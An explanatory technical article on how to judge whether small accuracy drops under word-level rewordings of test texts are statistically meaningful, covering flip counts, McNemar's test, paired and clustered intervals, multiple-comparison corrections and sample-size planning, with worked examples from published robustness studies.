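# Interpreting small accuracy drops when text classifiers are tested on reworded inputs: statistical significance, and average versus worst-case robustness

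## What a word-level perturbation test measures

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text one label from a fixed list. Examples include spam filters and sentiment models that sort product reviews into positive and negative. Developers evaluate a classifier on a test set of n texts that they kept out of training and whose correct labels they know. Accuracy is the share of those n texts that the classifier labels correctly.

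A word-level perturbation test measures how much accuracy a text classifier loses when its inputs are reworded, which high accuracy on the original texts doesn't tell us much about. The tester changes a few words in each test text in a way that should leave the correct label unchanged. For example, a sentiment model should give a radio review the same label whether it calls the reception "good" or "fantastic". The tester then runs the classifier again and subtracts the new accuracy from the old one. The difference, in percentage points, is the accuracy drop.

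The drop is often small. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026) removed accents and apostrophes from French test items or added typos. The stronger of their two settings changed roughly 5 to 10% of the words. Across 3,360 test items, the six language models they tested lost between 0.63 and 1.79 points.

### The parts of a perturbation rule

Changing a few words in a text involves many separate decisions. The perturbation rule is the full set of these decisions, and a variant of a text is any text the rule can produce from it.

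The tester first decides which words can be replaced, such as every word in the text or only adjectives that stand before a noun. The tester then chooses a source of candidate replacements. This can be a thesaurus, a language model that guesses a blanked-out word, or a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses lie close together. Embeddings tend to place antonyms close together too, since words like "good" and "bad" appear in similar sentences. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) therefore took their candidates from an embedding that pushes antonyms apart.

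Filters then remove bad candidates, such as those with too low a similarity score or the wrong part of speech. The filters are meant to keep variants valid, meaning that a human reader would still give them the original label, but no automatic filter guarantees this. The last setting is how many words to change, from one to all of them. *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026) includes tests with synonym substitution at 30%, 50% and 100%.

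When Jia and colleagues let every word of a film review change independently to one of a few similar words, the median review had 10^31 variants. Small differences in a test's design also matter when people compare results. In *TextAttack*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) broke 16 published methods down into interchangeable parts. Two of the 16 use the same language model to suggest replacements and the same kind of similarity filter, but differ in their cap on the number of changed words and in how they handle word fragments. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) complains that robustness numbers aren't directly comparable because researchers still rewrite the perturbation code for each study, and offers a fixed catalogue of 68 perturbations.

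### Picking one variant per text

A perturbation rule usually allows many variants of a text, but accuracy is calculated from one prediction per text. There are three common ways to get a single prediction from these variants.

The tester can use a fixed rewrite, choosing the new wording in advance, without using the classifier's output. For example, the tester might replace "good" with "fantastic" wherever a noun follows. Yu and colleagues also used fixed rewrites. They prepared the altered French texts once and tested all six models on them.

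The tester can instead draw a variant at random. Moradi and Samwald did this in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations* (2021) to imitate ordinary noise in writing. In one test, they repeated a randomly chosen word in each film review, and the accuracy of BERT, a language model widely used at the time, fell from 92.2% to 87.6%.

The remaining option is to search for a variant that the classifier gets wrong. A common procedure ranks the words of a text by their importance to the prediction, then tries replacements, starting with the most important word, and runs the classifier on each attempt. In an example from Morris and colleagues, a BERT-based sentiment model rated "Perfect performance by the actor" as positive with 99% probability. When a search method called TextFooler replaced "perfect" with "spotless", the model rated the sentence as negative with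 100% probability.

How the variants are chosen greatly affects what the drop in accuracy means, because a random draw shows the classifier's typical behaviour, while a search looks for variants it mislabels. Average-case accuracy is the expected accuracy when each text's variant is drawn at random from those the rule allows. Worst-case accuracy is the share of texts that the classifier labels correctly on every allowed variant. Jia and colleagues formalized this condition in 2019, and *S-GBT* (2026) states it in essentially the same form.

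Some published drops are the largest found across several kinds of edit. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) puts typos, split words, extra spaces and similar edits into one word-level group and reports the drop under whichever edit lowered a benchmark's score the most. Averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks, that drop is 6.5 points for Claude Opus 4.5 and 9.3 for GPT-5. Each edit was applied to a whole benchmark, and nobody searched for the worst wording of an individual question.

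### What the drop counts

Each test text yields two predictions, one before the change and one after, and each prediction is either correct or wrong. So every text falls into one of four cells:

| | Correct after the change | Wrong after the change |
|---|---|---|
| **Correct before the change** | a | b |
| **Wrong before the change** | c | d |

The letters are counts of texts and add up to n. A text in cell b is a harmful flip: the classifier had it right and lost it. A text in cell c is a helpful flip. Accuracy before the change is (a + b)/n and accuracy after it is (a + c)/n. Subtract the second from the first and a cancels:

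accuracy drop = (b − c)/n

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, use the same identity for image classifiers.

Helpful flips, where a change such as a random synonym corrects a mistake, are common and can cancel out most of the harmful ones. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026), a study of models that locate items on a computer screen, reports that a change of visual style turned 378 correct predictions wrong and 320 wrong ones correct, out of 4,680. The drop in accuracy is (378 − 320)/4,680, or 1.2 points. The flip rate, (b + c)/n, is 14.9%, about twelve times as large.

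The same thing happens with text. Tran reports that swapping easily confused words had a net effect near zero on every model he tried, although around fifty answers changed on each. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) put irrelevant text before benchmark questions and sampled repeated answers to each question. On one benchmark, GPT-4.1's average accuracy was unchanged to one decimal place, but its accuracy on individual questions rose or fell by an average of 4.3 points, after a correction for sampling noise.

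The flip rate counts changes in correctness, not every change in prediction. With five possible labels, a classifier can move from one wrong label to another, and the text stays in cell d. This can't happen with two labels, so every changed prediction is a harmful or a helpful flip, as the derivation in *TIVS* (2026) shows.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced invariance tests, which are closely related to perturbation tests. The tester makes a label-preserving change to an input and counts a failure whenever the prediction changes, so the test doesn't need correct labels. When Ribeiro and colleagues swapped neutral words for other neutral words in tweets about airlines, five sentiment models had failure rates between 9.4% and 16.2%. These rates are not accuracy drops and should not be reported in the same column as them.

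### A worked example: Amazon reviews at Wells Fargo

A small experiment from the bank Wells Fargo, published in August 2020, is an example of such a test. Its classifiers are tiny by 2026 standards, but the design is easy to follow and the accuracy drops are typical in size.

In *Model Robustness with Text Classification*, Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2020) used only positive and negative Amazon reviews of electronics. Their test set has 18,376 reviews of each kind, so n = 36,752 and random guessing would score 50%. Their main classifier was a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides filters along the text to detect short runs of words. It reached 90.1% accuracy on the original reviews.

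They attacked this CNN with six replacement rules and two insertion rules, each defined by a pair of parts of speech. They describe the adjective–noun rule most fully.

1. Software tags the part of speech of each word in the review and finds every adjective followed by a noun.
2. A search that uses the CNN's own gradients supplies candidate adjectives. These are words that increase the CNN's error when attached to the front or end of the reviews.
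3. A candidate survives if it has the same polarity as the original adjective (positive for positive, say) and a cosine similarity above 0.45 in a standard word embedding.
4. The program substitutes the surviving candidates, most similar first, and tests whether the CNN's prediction flips.
5. BERT estimates how likely the new word is in that position, and candidates with a probability below 0.001 drop out.

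The list for the phrase "good thing" in one review contained 21 adjectives, including "great", "useful", "healthy" and "true". The language-model filter is stricter. Singh and colleagues show four candidates that reached it for "additional sound" in the same review ("many", "extra", "full" and "total"), and only "extra" passed.

One example review calls a device easy to use but complains that "selection of a station to listen to with good reception is difficult". The review is negative, and the model gave "negative" a probability of 0.556, just enough to label it correctly. Changing "good" to "fantastic" lowered that probability to 0.325, so the predicted label became positive, which counts as one harmful flip. The table shows how each of the eight rules can change the same sentence, along with the CNN's accuracy after the rule was applied to the whole test set.

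| Rule | Effect on the example sentence | CNN accuracy | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an adjective after an adverb | None, the sentence has no such pair | 87.6% | 2.5 |
| Replace an adverb before an adjective | None | 87.9% | 2.2 |
| Replace an adjective before a noun | "good reception" becomes "fantastic reception" | 86.2% | 3.9 |
| Replace a noun after an adjective | "good" stays, "reception" can change | 87.2% | 2.9 |
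| Replace a verb before a noun | None | 88.7% | 1.4 |
| Replace a noun after a verb | None | 89.2% | 0.9 |
| Insert an adverb before an adjective | An adverb can go before "easy", "good" or "difficult" | 87.2% | 2.9 |
| Insert an adjective after an adverb | None | 86.2% | 3.9 |

(The middle column assumes that the two words of a pair stand next to each other, as they do in the published adjective–noun examples.)

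Five of the eight rules leave this sentence unchanged. Whole reviews are longer, so a rule is more likely to apply, but some will still contain no eligible pair, and the classifier's predictions for those can't change. A rule's coverage is the share of test texts it changes. Singh and colleagues don't report coverage, so differences in it could explain part of the spread between 86.2% and 89.2%. They say the six replacement rules cause an average drop of about 3%, but the mean of the six figures is 2.3 points.

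In a second experiment, they collected replacements that had changed the CNN's predictions and turned them into general rules. For example, every "good" before a noun becomes "fantastic", every "small" becomes "tiny", and every "smooth" becomes "soft". One rule turns "first" into "second", which is hard to justify as a synonym. They then applied the rules to two classifiers that had not been used to find them. One was an LSTM, which processes a text word by word while keeping a memory of what came before, and the other was DistilBERT, a compact relative of BERT.

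| Words changed | CNN | LSTM | DistilBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.1% | 89.1% | 93.0% |
| 1 | 87.4% | 86.1% | 92.0% |
| 2 | 85.9% | 85.2% | 90.4% |
| 3 | 85.7% | 84.9% | 88.4% |

The CNN column comes from a search run on the CNN itself, while the other two use rules carried over from that search, so the columns differ in method as well as model. The reporting also has small errors. The LSTM starts at 89.0% in the text and 89.1% in the table, its printed drops for two and three words are off by 0.1 or 0.2 points, and its one-word drop is up to about 4% in the text but 3% in the table. These errors don't change the overall results much, but a tenth of a point is not negligible when the drops are this small.

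More importantly, Singh and colleagues give no flip counts, and no confidence intervals to help a reader decide whether a drop exceeds sampling noise. They also report only one accuracy per model and condition, with no repeated training runs to show how much the drop varies between two CNNs trained in the same way.

Because the flip counts are missing, the published accuracies for the adjective–noun rule are consistent with any flip rate from about 3.9% to 23.7%. Accuracy fell by 3.9 points on 36,752 reviews, so b − c is about 1,430. If there were no helpful flips, b is also about 1,430, which gives the lower rate. If all of the roughly 3,640 reviews that the CNN had originally misclassified flipped to correct, b is about 5,070, which gives the higher rate.

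The search step makes the low end more plausible but doesn't establish it. The program tried candidate words and checked whether each flipped the prediction. If it skipped reviews that the CNN already had wrong, c is zero by construction. If it looked for any change of prediction, it would have corrected some of the CNN's mistakes, and the 3.9 points would understate the harmful flips it found. Singh and colleagues don't specify which it did. Either way, the figure isn't the chance that an arbitrary near-synonym spoils a prediction, because the program could try a whole list of adjectives, already selected for their effect on this CNN, and needed only one to work.

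## Whether a drop exceeds sampling noise

A measured accuracy drop depends partly on which texts are in the test set. Another 1,000 reviews from the same source would give a slightly different drop, even with the same classifier and perturbation rule. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population. The measured drop is an estimate of the true drop across that whole population.

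A significance test assumes the null hypothesis that the true drop is zero and calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the measured one. By convention, researchers call a result significant when p is below 0.05.

### McNemar's test

Quinn McNemar published a test for paired yes-or-no outcomes in 1947. Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020) call it the standard way to compare two classifiers on the same data in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*. The arithmetic is the same for a perturbation test, which compares one classifier's results on two versions of each text.

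Suppose that a text drawn from the population has probability p_b of a harmful flip and probability p_c of a helpful flip. The true drop is p_b − p_c, so the null hypothesis is that p_b = p_c. Now consider only the texts that flipped. If the null hypothesis holds, each of them is a harmful flip with probability

p_b / (p_b + p_c) = 1/2

If the texts are independent of each other, the harmful flips behave like heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin:

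b ~ Binomial(b + c, 1/2)

The texts that stayed right or stayed wrong don't enter the calculation at all. For b greater than c, the exact two-sided p-value is twice the probability of getting b or more heads:

p = 2 × Σ C(b + c, k) / 2^(b + c), summed from k = b to k = b + c

There is also an approximate form for larger counts. Under the null hypothesis, b − c has mean 0 and variance b + c, so the tester can calculate

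χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

and call the drop significant at the 0.05 level if the result exceeds 3.84.

Suppose a classifier's accuracy on 1,000 texts falls from 90.0% to 89.1%. Different numbers of flips can produce this net loss of nine correct classifications. The table compares nine harmful flips and no helpful ones with 20 harmful and 11 helpful ones.

| | b = 9, c = 0 | b = 20, c = 11 |
|---|---|---|
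| Drop (points) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Flip rate | 0.9% | 3.1% |
| Exact p-value | 0.004 | 0.15 |
| Mid-p value | 0.002 | 0.11 |
| χ² | 9.0 | 2.6 |
| p-value from χ² | 0.003 | 0.11 |

Nine heads in nine tosses would be strong evidence against a fair coin, but 20 heads in 31 tosses would not. The same drop is therefore significant in one case and not in the other, and a reader who sees only the two accuracies can't tell which case applies.

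The mid-p value in the table counts only half the probability of the observed result. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, compared several versions of the test and concluded that the mid-p and chi-squared versions are better than the exact one, which is too cautious. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* follows their advice, using the chi-squared version in general and the mid-p version when there are fewer than 20 flips.

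All of these versions of the test need a fixed rewrite or one drawn at random. A search looks for rewrites that turn correct predictions into errors, so harmful and helpful flips are no longer equally likely by chance, and a drop found that way needs a different comparison.

### A confidence interval for the drop

A p-value doesn't show how large the true drop might be. For that, give each text a score of +1 for a harmful flip, −1 for a helpful flip and 0 otherwise. The mean score is (b − c)/n, which is the drop d as a fraction. The mean of the squared scores is (b + c)/n, because both kinds of flip count as 1 when squared. The variance of the scores is therefore (b + c)/n − d². Dividing by n and taking the square root gives the standard error of the drop, and the 95% interval is

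d ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

This is Miller's paired formula for right-or-wrong scores, except that it divides by n at one step where he divides by n − 1. The difference is negligible for test sets of ordinary size.

With b = 9 and c = 0 on 1,000 texts, the interval runs from 0.3 to 1.5 points. With b = 20 and c = 11, it runs from −0.2 to 2.0 points. The second interval includes zero, but it also includes a loss of almost two points, so it does not show that the rewording is harmless. The test set may be too small to show the harm.

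The interval is less reliable on small test sets. If no text flips, the formula gives 0 ± 0, even though the true drop may not be zero. For example, if 3% of all texts in the population flipped, a test set of 100 would still contain no flips about 5% of the time.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured this kind of failure by simulation. The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies the factor of 1.96. They generated thousands of artificial test sets with known true accuracies and checked how often the intervals contained the true value. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval for one model's accuracy contained it only 92.5% of the time. On small test sets, paired intervals for the difference between two models also contained the true value too rarely, as did intervals from the bootstrap, a resampling method described below.

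Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian interval for small test sets. Their paired version starts with many possible combinations of two true accuracies and a correlation between them. It weights each combination by how well it fits the observed results, then takes the range that contains 95% of the weight. They agree that the ordinary formulas work well with thousands of examples, but deliberately set no fixed size at which those formulas become reliable.

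### What goes wrong without pairing

A common mistake is to treat the two accuracies as if they came from separate samples of texts. The standard error of the difference would then be

√(0.900 × 0.100/1,000 + 0.891 × 0.109/1,000) = 0.0137

The resulting interval is 0.9 ± 2.7 points and the p-value is about 0.5. Both are the same for the two cases in the table, because the formula uses only the accuracies. An ordinary chi-squared test on the counts of correct and wrong predictions has the same problem. *TRIAGE*, a 2026 review of how to evaluate clinical AI, points out that this test assumes independent observations.

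The two predictions on a text are strongly correlated, because a classifier that gets the original right will usually get a lightly edited version right as well. With b = 9 harmful flips and c = 0 helpful ones, the correlation between correctness before and after the change is 0.95. With b = 20 and c = 11, it is 0.84. If the predictions were independent, about 187 of the 1,000 texts would flip (98 harmful flips and 89 helpful ones). The unpaired formula includes the noise from all 187, so when only nine texts flipped, its standard error is about 4.6 times too large.

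Miller gives a formula for calculating the paired standard error from the two separate standard errors and this correlation, so he encourages authors to publish the correlation. If they publish neither the correlation nor the flip counts, a reader can still work out the worst case, because b + c can't exceed the number of errors before the change plus the number after it. This is the same limit used earlier for the adjective–noun rule.

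This is enough to judge one of the drops in the Wells Fargo experiment. When Singh and colleagues applied their one-word rules to DistilBERT, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 92.0%. If they used all 36,752 reviews, it made about 2,570 errors before the change and 2,940 after it, so there were at most about 5,510 flips. Even with that many flips, the interval is 1.0 ± 0.4 points, so the drop exceeds sampling noise. McNemar's test is reasonable for DistilBERT's drop but not for the CNN's, because the program searched for the replacements using the CNN.

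### McNemar's test on 23 language models

Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, applied McNemar's test to 23 language models with about 0.3 billion to 235 billion parameters. They used 15,858 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of academic knowledge; 1,000 questions from SQuAD, where the answer is a stretch of text in a Wikipedia passage; and AMEGA, a set of 135 open questions about clinical cases. McNemar's test applies to MMLU and SQuAD as it does to a text classifier, because an MMLU answer is either right or wrong, and so is a SQuAD answer if only an exact match counts.

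Kostić and colleagues prepared two rewrites of each item. For the synonym version, they had a language model (Llama-3.3-70B) replace words but keep specialist terms and, in SQuAD, the answer string. For the syntax version, a parser identified possible changes to the sentence structure, such as from active to passive, and the same model made one of them. They fixed the wording in advance for all 23 models.

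The synonym rewrites lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, and the drop had a p-value below 0.001 for 22 of the 23 models. The syntax rewrites lowered it by an average of 1.6 points. Among the smaller drops, size did not predict which were statistically significant.

| Test set | Model | Rewrite | Drop (points) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Llama-3.2-1B | Synonyms | 0.9 | below 0.001 |
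| MMLU | gemma-3-1b | Syntax | 0.8 | not significant |
| SQuAD | Mistral-Large | Syntax | 1.8 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| SQuAD | Llama-3.2-3B | Syntax | 1.8 | not significant |
| SQuAD | Mistral-Small-3.2 | Syntax | 1.9 | 0.01 to 0.05 |
| SQuAD | GPT-OSS-20b | Syntax | 1.9 | not significant |
| SQuAD | gemini-2.5-flash | Syntax | 2.9 | below 0.001 |
| SQuAD | GPT-5-Nano | Syntax | 3.2 | 0.01 to 0.05 |

Kostić and colleagues don't include flip counts in their table of results, but the chi-squared formula gives a rough idea of them. On 1,000 questions, a drop of 1.9 points means that b − c = 19. Such a drop is significant only if 19²/(b + c) exceeds 3.84, which means that b + c is at most 93. So Mistral-Small, whose drop was significant, had no more than about 93 flips, and GPT-OSS-20b, whose drop was not, had more. Their flip counts could differ by a handful or by hundreds. Both models lost 19 questions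 net, so the asterisk beside Mistral-Small's result is no reason to call GPT-OSS-20b more robust.

The same calculation explains why GPT-5-Nano has the larger drop but the weaker evidence. Its p-value implies more than about 150 flips on the 1,000 questions, while that of gemini-2.5-flash implies fewer than about 80. On MMLU, Llama-3.2-1B must have flipped on fewer than about 12% of the questions, and gemma-3-1b on more than about a quarter of them. (These limits come from the uncorrected χ² and would be somewhat lower for the exact test.)

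The Llama-3.2-1B result also shows that a statistically significant drop need not matter in practice. The model scored 25.7% on the original four-option questions, about the same as random guessing, so it had almost no accuracy above chance to lose. Zhu, Mak and colleagues (2020) point out in *NLPStatTest* that even a tiny difference between two systems becomes significant on a large enough test set. They therefore recommend reporting the size of the difference along with the p-value.

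Kostić and colleagues also use asterisks to mark McNemar test results for AMEGA. AMEGA answers receive graded scores based on weighted criteria. The asterisks are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't explain how these scores were converted into the right-or-wrong outcomes that McNemar's test needs.

### Several variants of one text

A tester who draws five variants of each of 200 texts has 1,000 pairs of predictions but only 200 independent texts. If a classifier's prediction for a text depends heavily on one word, its predictions for several variants of that text may flip together, but McNemar's test would treat those flips as independent.

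Suppose that nine of the 1,000 variants are harmful flips and none are helpful. Treating the variants as independent gives an exact p-value of 0.004, as before. But if all nine flips come from two reviews, five from one and four from the other, then two reviews got worse and none got better. Counting by review gives a two-sided p-value of 0.5, the same as for two heads in two coin tosses.

The usual remedy for larger numbers is a clustered standard error, where each cluster is one text with all its variants. In Miller's version for paired data, the tester subtracts the overall drop from each variant's score of +1, −1 or 0 and adds up the results within each cluster. The tester then squares each cluster's total, sums the squares, takes the square root and divides by the total number of variants. If flips within a text tend to go in the same direction, they add up before the squaring step and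 the standard error grows. In the example with two reviews, the interval widens from 0.9 ± 0.6 points to 0.9 ± 1.2 points.

Accounting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. Miller calculated standard errors both ways for Anthropic models' scores on three benchmarks. On DROP, which has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On MGSM, which contains the same 250 mathematics questions in ten languages, it was 1.9 times as large. On RACE-H, a set of reading questions from school exams, it was only 1.1 times as large.

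Miller also lists SQuAD among the benchmarks with several questions per passage. If some of the 1,000 questions Kostić and colleagues sampled share a passage, their SQuAD p-values are probably a little too small.

*evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, also resamples whole clusters to estimate uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) keeps all paraphrases of a question together when resampling. It also cites a finding by Messing that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors that are 40 to 60% too small.

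*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) relates Miller's formula to a mixed-effects model, which gives each cluster its own random shift in difficulty. The model uses one variance for all clusters' shifts, while Miller's formula takes the correlations directly from the data. Miller's formula seems safer for word-level perturbations, because a short text may have two nearly identical variants while a long one has thousands of different ones.

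In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals were still too narrow on test sets with few texts. Among the methods they tried, only a Bayesian model that included the clusters gave the right coverage at every test-set size.

Language models often choose their words partly at random, so an answer can change from right to wrong even if the text stays the same. McNemar's test remains valid with one answer per version, because this randomness is as likely to help as to harm when the true drop is zero. But the extra flips make a real drop harder to detect. Miller advises sampling several answers per question and averaging them before calculating the standard error. The scores are then fractions, so a paired t-test on the differences between the averages replaces McNemar's test.

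### Many rules and many models

Kostić and colleagues tested 23 models on three benchmarks with two kinds of rewrite, which makes 138 tests. If no rewrite had any true effect, about one test in 20, or seven in total, would still be significant at the 0.05 level. About half of these would be apparent improvements, since the test is two-sided. The false positives would also tend to occur together, because all 23 models answered the same rewritten questions and one unlucky set of questions could produce false positives for many models.

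Kostić and colleagues don't mention a correction for multiple comparisons. Their table marks 93 of the 138 results as significant, far more than the seven or so expected by chance, so the rewrites clearly have real effects, though individual results close to the threshold remain in doubt.

The simplest correction is Bonferroni's, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a study of reworded medical cases, used McNemar's test to compare how often all annotators agreed. A correction factor of 5 lowered its threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. For 138 tests, the threshold would be about 0.0004.

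Holm's method is somewhat less strict but gives the same protection against even one false positive. It sorts the p-values and compares the smallest with 0.05/138, the next with 0.05/137 and so on, stopping at the first failure. In the table by Kostić and colleagues, 71 results have a p-value below 0.001. Even if all 71 passed, the threshold for the next result would be 0.05/67, or about 0.0007. The other 22 significant results all have larger p-values, so none would remain significant. They include the drops of 1.8 and 1.9 points for the two Mistral models, so the contrast with Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-OSS-20b disappears.

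The Benjamini–Hochberg method accepts some false positives but limits their expected share among the significant results. It would keep all 80 results with a p-value below 0.01 and perhaps some of the other 13. It is better suited to a broad survey of models and rules, where a few mistakes are tolerable. Holm's method is better when a single claim matters, for example that every rule tested affects a particular model.

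Whichever method the tester picks has to account for every comparison made. *evalci* corrects across all pairs of models, including those that a user might leave out of a report. The same applies when a tester tries several kinds of edit and singles out the largest drop. If five independent edits have no true effect, there is a 23% chance that at least one looks significant at the 5% level.

### Bootstrap resamples are not new data

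The bootstrap estimates the uncertainty in an accuracy drop by resampling the test set. A program draws n texts at random from the n test texts, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps the predictions for the original and reworded versions of each text together and calculates the drop. It repeats this perhaps 1,000 times. The standard deviation of the 1,000 drops estimates the standard error, and the range of the middle 95% is a 95% confidence interval.

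The mistake is to run a t-test on the 1,000 drops as if each were a separate experiment. With b = 20 and c = 11 on 1,000 texts, the resampled drops average about 0.9 points and have a standard deviation of about 0.56 points. The true evidence is weak, since 0.9/0.56 is only 1.6. But a t-test divides the standard deviation by √1,000 again:

t = 0.9 / (0.56/√1,000) ≈ 51

The p-value is then practically zero. With 4,000 resamples, t would be about 102, even without any new texts. A correct bootstrap test uses the share of resamples in which the drop is zero or negative. Here that share is roughly 5%, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.11, in line with the χ² result.

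*Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* appears to contain this mistake. Its methods section describes "paired one-sided t-tests over 1,000 bootstrap resamples of the test set". These tests compare differently trained models on the original texts, not performance on original and perturbed texts. The baseline and a model trained with some medical terms masked both have a micro-F1 score of 0.668, yet the reported p-value for the masked model's advantage is below 0.001.

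The results section's wording is vaguer and could also describe a valid bootstrap test, but a valid test would be unlikely to give that p-value. The masked model's precision is about two points lower than the baseline's and its recall about two points higher, so the two models must disagree on many predictions. With that much disagreement, sampling noise should be much larger than a difference too small to show in the third decimal place.

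The mistake doesn't affect the main perturbation result. Under the most severe perturbation, the baseline's micro-F1 falls from 0.668 to 0.573, and the 95% intervals for these scores are only ±0.002 to ±0.004.

### Tests for F1

Many papers report F1 instead of accuracy, and the right test depends on which F1 they mean. F1 combines precision (the share of texts given a label that should have it) with recall (the share of texts that should have a label that are given it). It is calculated from a whole set of predictions, not by averaging scores for single texts, so McNemar's test and the paired interval above don't apply to it.

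A permutation test can show whether a drop in F1 exceeds sampling noise. For each text, the program swaps the predictions on the original and reworded versions with probability 1/2, then recalculates the difference in F1. It repeats this several thousand times, and the p-value is the share of repetitions with a difference at least as large as the observed one. With accuracy instead of F1, each swap turns a harmful flip (right to wrong) into a helpful one (wrong to right) or the reverse, so the procedure reproduces the exact McNemar test. If each text has several variants, the program has to swap all of them together.

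The bootstrap can give an interval for the drop in F1 if the test set is large. Bowyer and colleagues simulated a single model's F1 and found that bootstrap intervals were too narrow on small test sets. They recommend a Bayesian interval based on the counts of true and false positives and negatives.

SQuAD uses a different F1, which scores each question from 0 to 1 by how many words the model's answer shares with the correct answer. The overall F1 is the mean of these scores, so a paired t-test on the per-question differences is suitable. Kostić and colleagues also report this F1, but they print their SQuAD asterisks only beside the exact-match results.

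## How many test texts a small drop requires

A significance test on a few hundred texts can easily miss a true drop of one or two percentage points. The test's power is the probability that it gives a significant result when a true drop of a given size exists. With 30% power, about seven in ten experiments would fail to detect the drop. Researchers usually aim for 80% power.

The minimum detectable drop is the smallest true drop that a test set would show as significant with 80% probability. Smaller drops can still give a significant result, but less often. For a true drop 70% as large, this happens about half the time.

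### The formula for paired data

Let ψ be the flip rate in the whole population of texts and δ the true drop, both as fractions. The +1, −1 and 0 scores used to compute the confidence interval have variance ψ − δ², which equals ψ if there is no true drop.

McNemar's test finds a measured drop significant if it exceeds 1.96 × √(ψ/n). The measured drop varies around δ with a standard error of √((ψ − δ²)/n), and 80% of the time it is higher than δ minus 0.84 standard errors. To reach 80% power, these two values must be equal:

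δ − 0.84 × √((ψ − δ²)/n) = 1.96 × √(ψ/n)

Solving for n gives the number of texts:

n = (1.96 × √ψ + 0.84 × √(ψ − δ²))² / δ²

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) credits the large-sample formula to Connor (1987) and uses a slightly simpler version with ψ − δ² in both places. For a 1-point drop at a 5% flip rate, the sample sizes from the two versions differ by about six texts.

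| True drop (points) | Texts needed at a 2% flip rate | At 5% | At 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6,300 | 15,700 | 31,400 |
| 1 | 1,600 | 3,900 | 7,800 |
| 2 | 390 | 980 | 2,000 |
| 3 | Impossible | 430 | 870 |

(A drop can't be larger than the flip rate, so a 3-point drop is impossible when only 2% of texts flip.)

Halving the drop roughly quadruples the number of texts needed to detect it. If the drop stays the same, doubling the flip rate roughly doubles that number, because the additional flips add noise. For example, a rule that causes 1.5% harmful and 0.5% helpful flips lowers accuracy by one point, and so does a rule that causes 3% harmful and 2% helpful flips, but detecting the second drop takes about two and a half times as many texts.

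For small drops, the formula can be turned round to give the minimum detectable drop for a test set of fixed size:

minimum detectable drop ≈ 2.8 × √(ψ/n)

At a 5% flip rate, the smallest detectable drop is about 2.0 points with 1,000 texts and about 0.33 points with 36,752 texts, the size of the Amazon test set used by Singh and colleagues. At a 15% flip rate, the upper limit for their DistilBERT test, the smallest detectable drop on that test set is still only about 0.6 points.

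All these figures are for a single two-sided test. A one-sided test, which checks only for a drop, requires about 3,100 texts instead of 3,900 to detect a 1-point drop at a 5% flip rate. Correcting for multiple comparisons increases the number of texts required. A Bonferroni correction for 138 tests, the number Kostić and colleagues ran, would multiply it by about 2.5.

### Finding a flip rate to put into the formula

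No test-set size is sufficient for every perturbation test, because the flip rate depends on the rule and the classifier. In *When LLMs get significantly worse*, Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) say of compressed language models that there is no general answer to how many examples are needed to detect a 0.2-point drop, because power also depends on the flip rate.

A tester can estimate the flip rate by running the rule on a pilot sample, but a small pilot gives only a rough estimate. If 10 of 200 texts flip, the estimate is 5%, with a 95% interval from about 2.7% to 9.0%. Detecting a 1-point drop could then require from about 2,100 to 7,000 texts. Planning with a flip rate near the top of the interval is safer.

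A large language model's answers can flip even when the text stays the same. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1 8B repeatedly on about 25,000 benchmark questions, with random word choice switched off. They repeated the same command once, then tried different software, a different number of processors and different hardware. Rounding errors alone flipped 1.3% to 2.8% of the answers. If a rewording test on this model had the same background flip rate, detecting a 1-point drop would take roughly 1,000 to 2,200 questions, even before counting flips caused by the rewording.

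Adding texts that can't flip doesn't change the test's power, because it shrinks the flip rate and the average drop in the same proportion as it enlarges the test set. Kübler and colleagues therefore recommend removing examples that are unlikely to flip. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions, they ran the model ten times with some randomness and removed questions whose results never changed. This cut the benchmark by almost half but kept 86% of the flips caused by one kind of compression and 89% of those caused by another. The drop is larger on the remaining questions than on the full set, so testers have to report which set they used.

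Extra variants of the same text add less information than new texts. If each text has m variants and the correlation between their scores is ρ, a test needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many variants as it would if the scores were independent. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) describes an experiment with 36 programming tasks and 13 repetitions of each, or 468 pairs of results per model. The multiplier ranged from 2.4 to 12.4, so the 468 pairs gave as much information as about 38 to 195 independent pairs.

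### Estimating power by simulation

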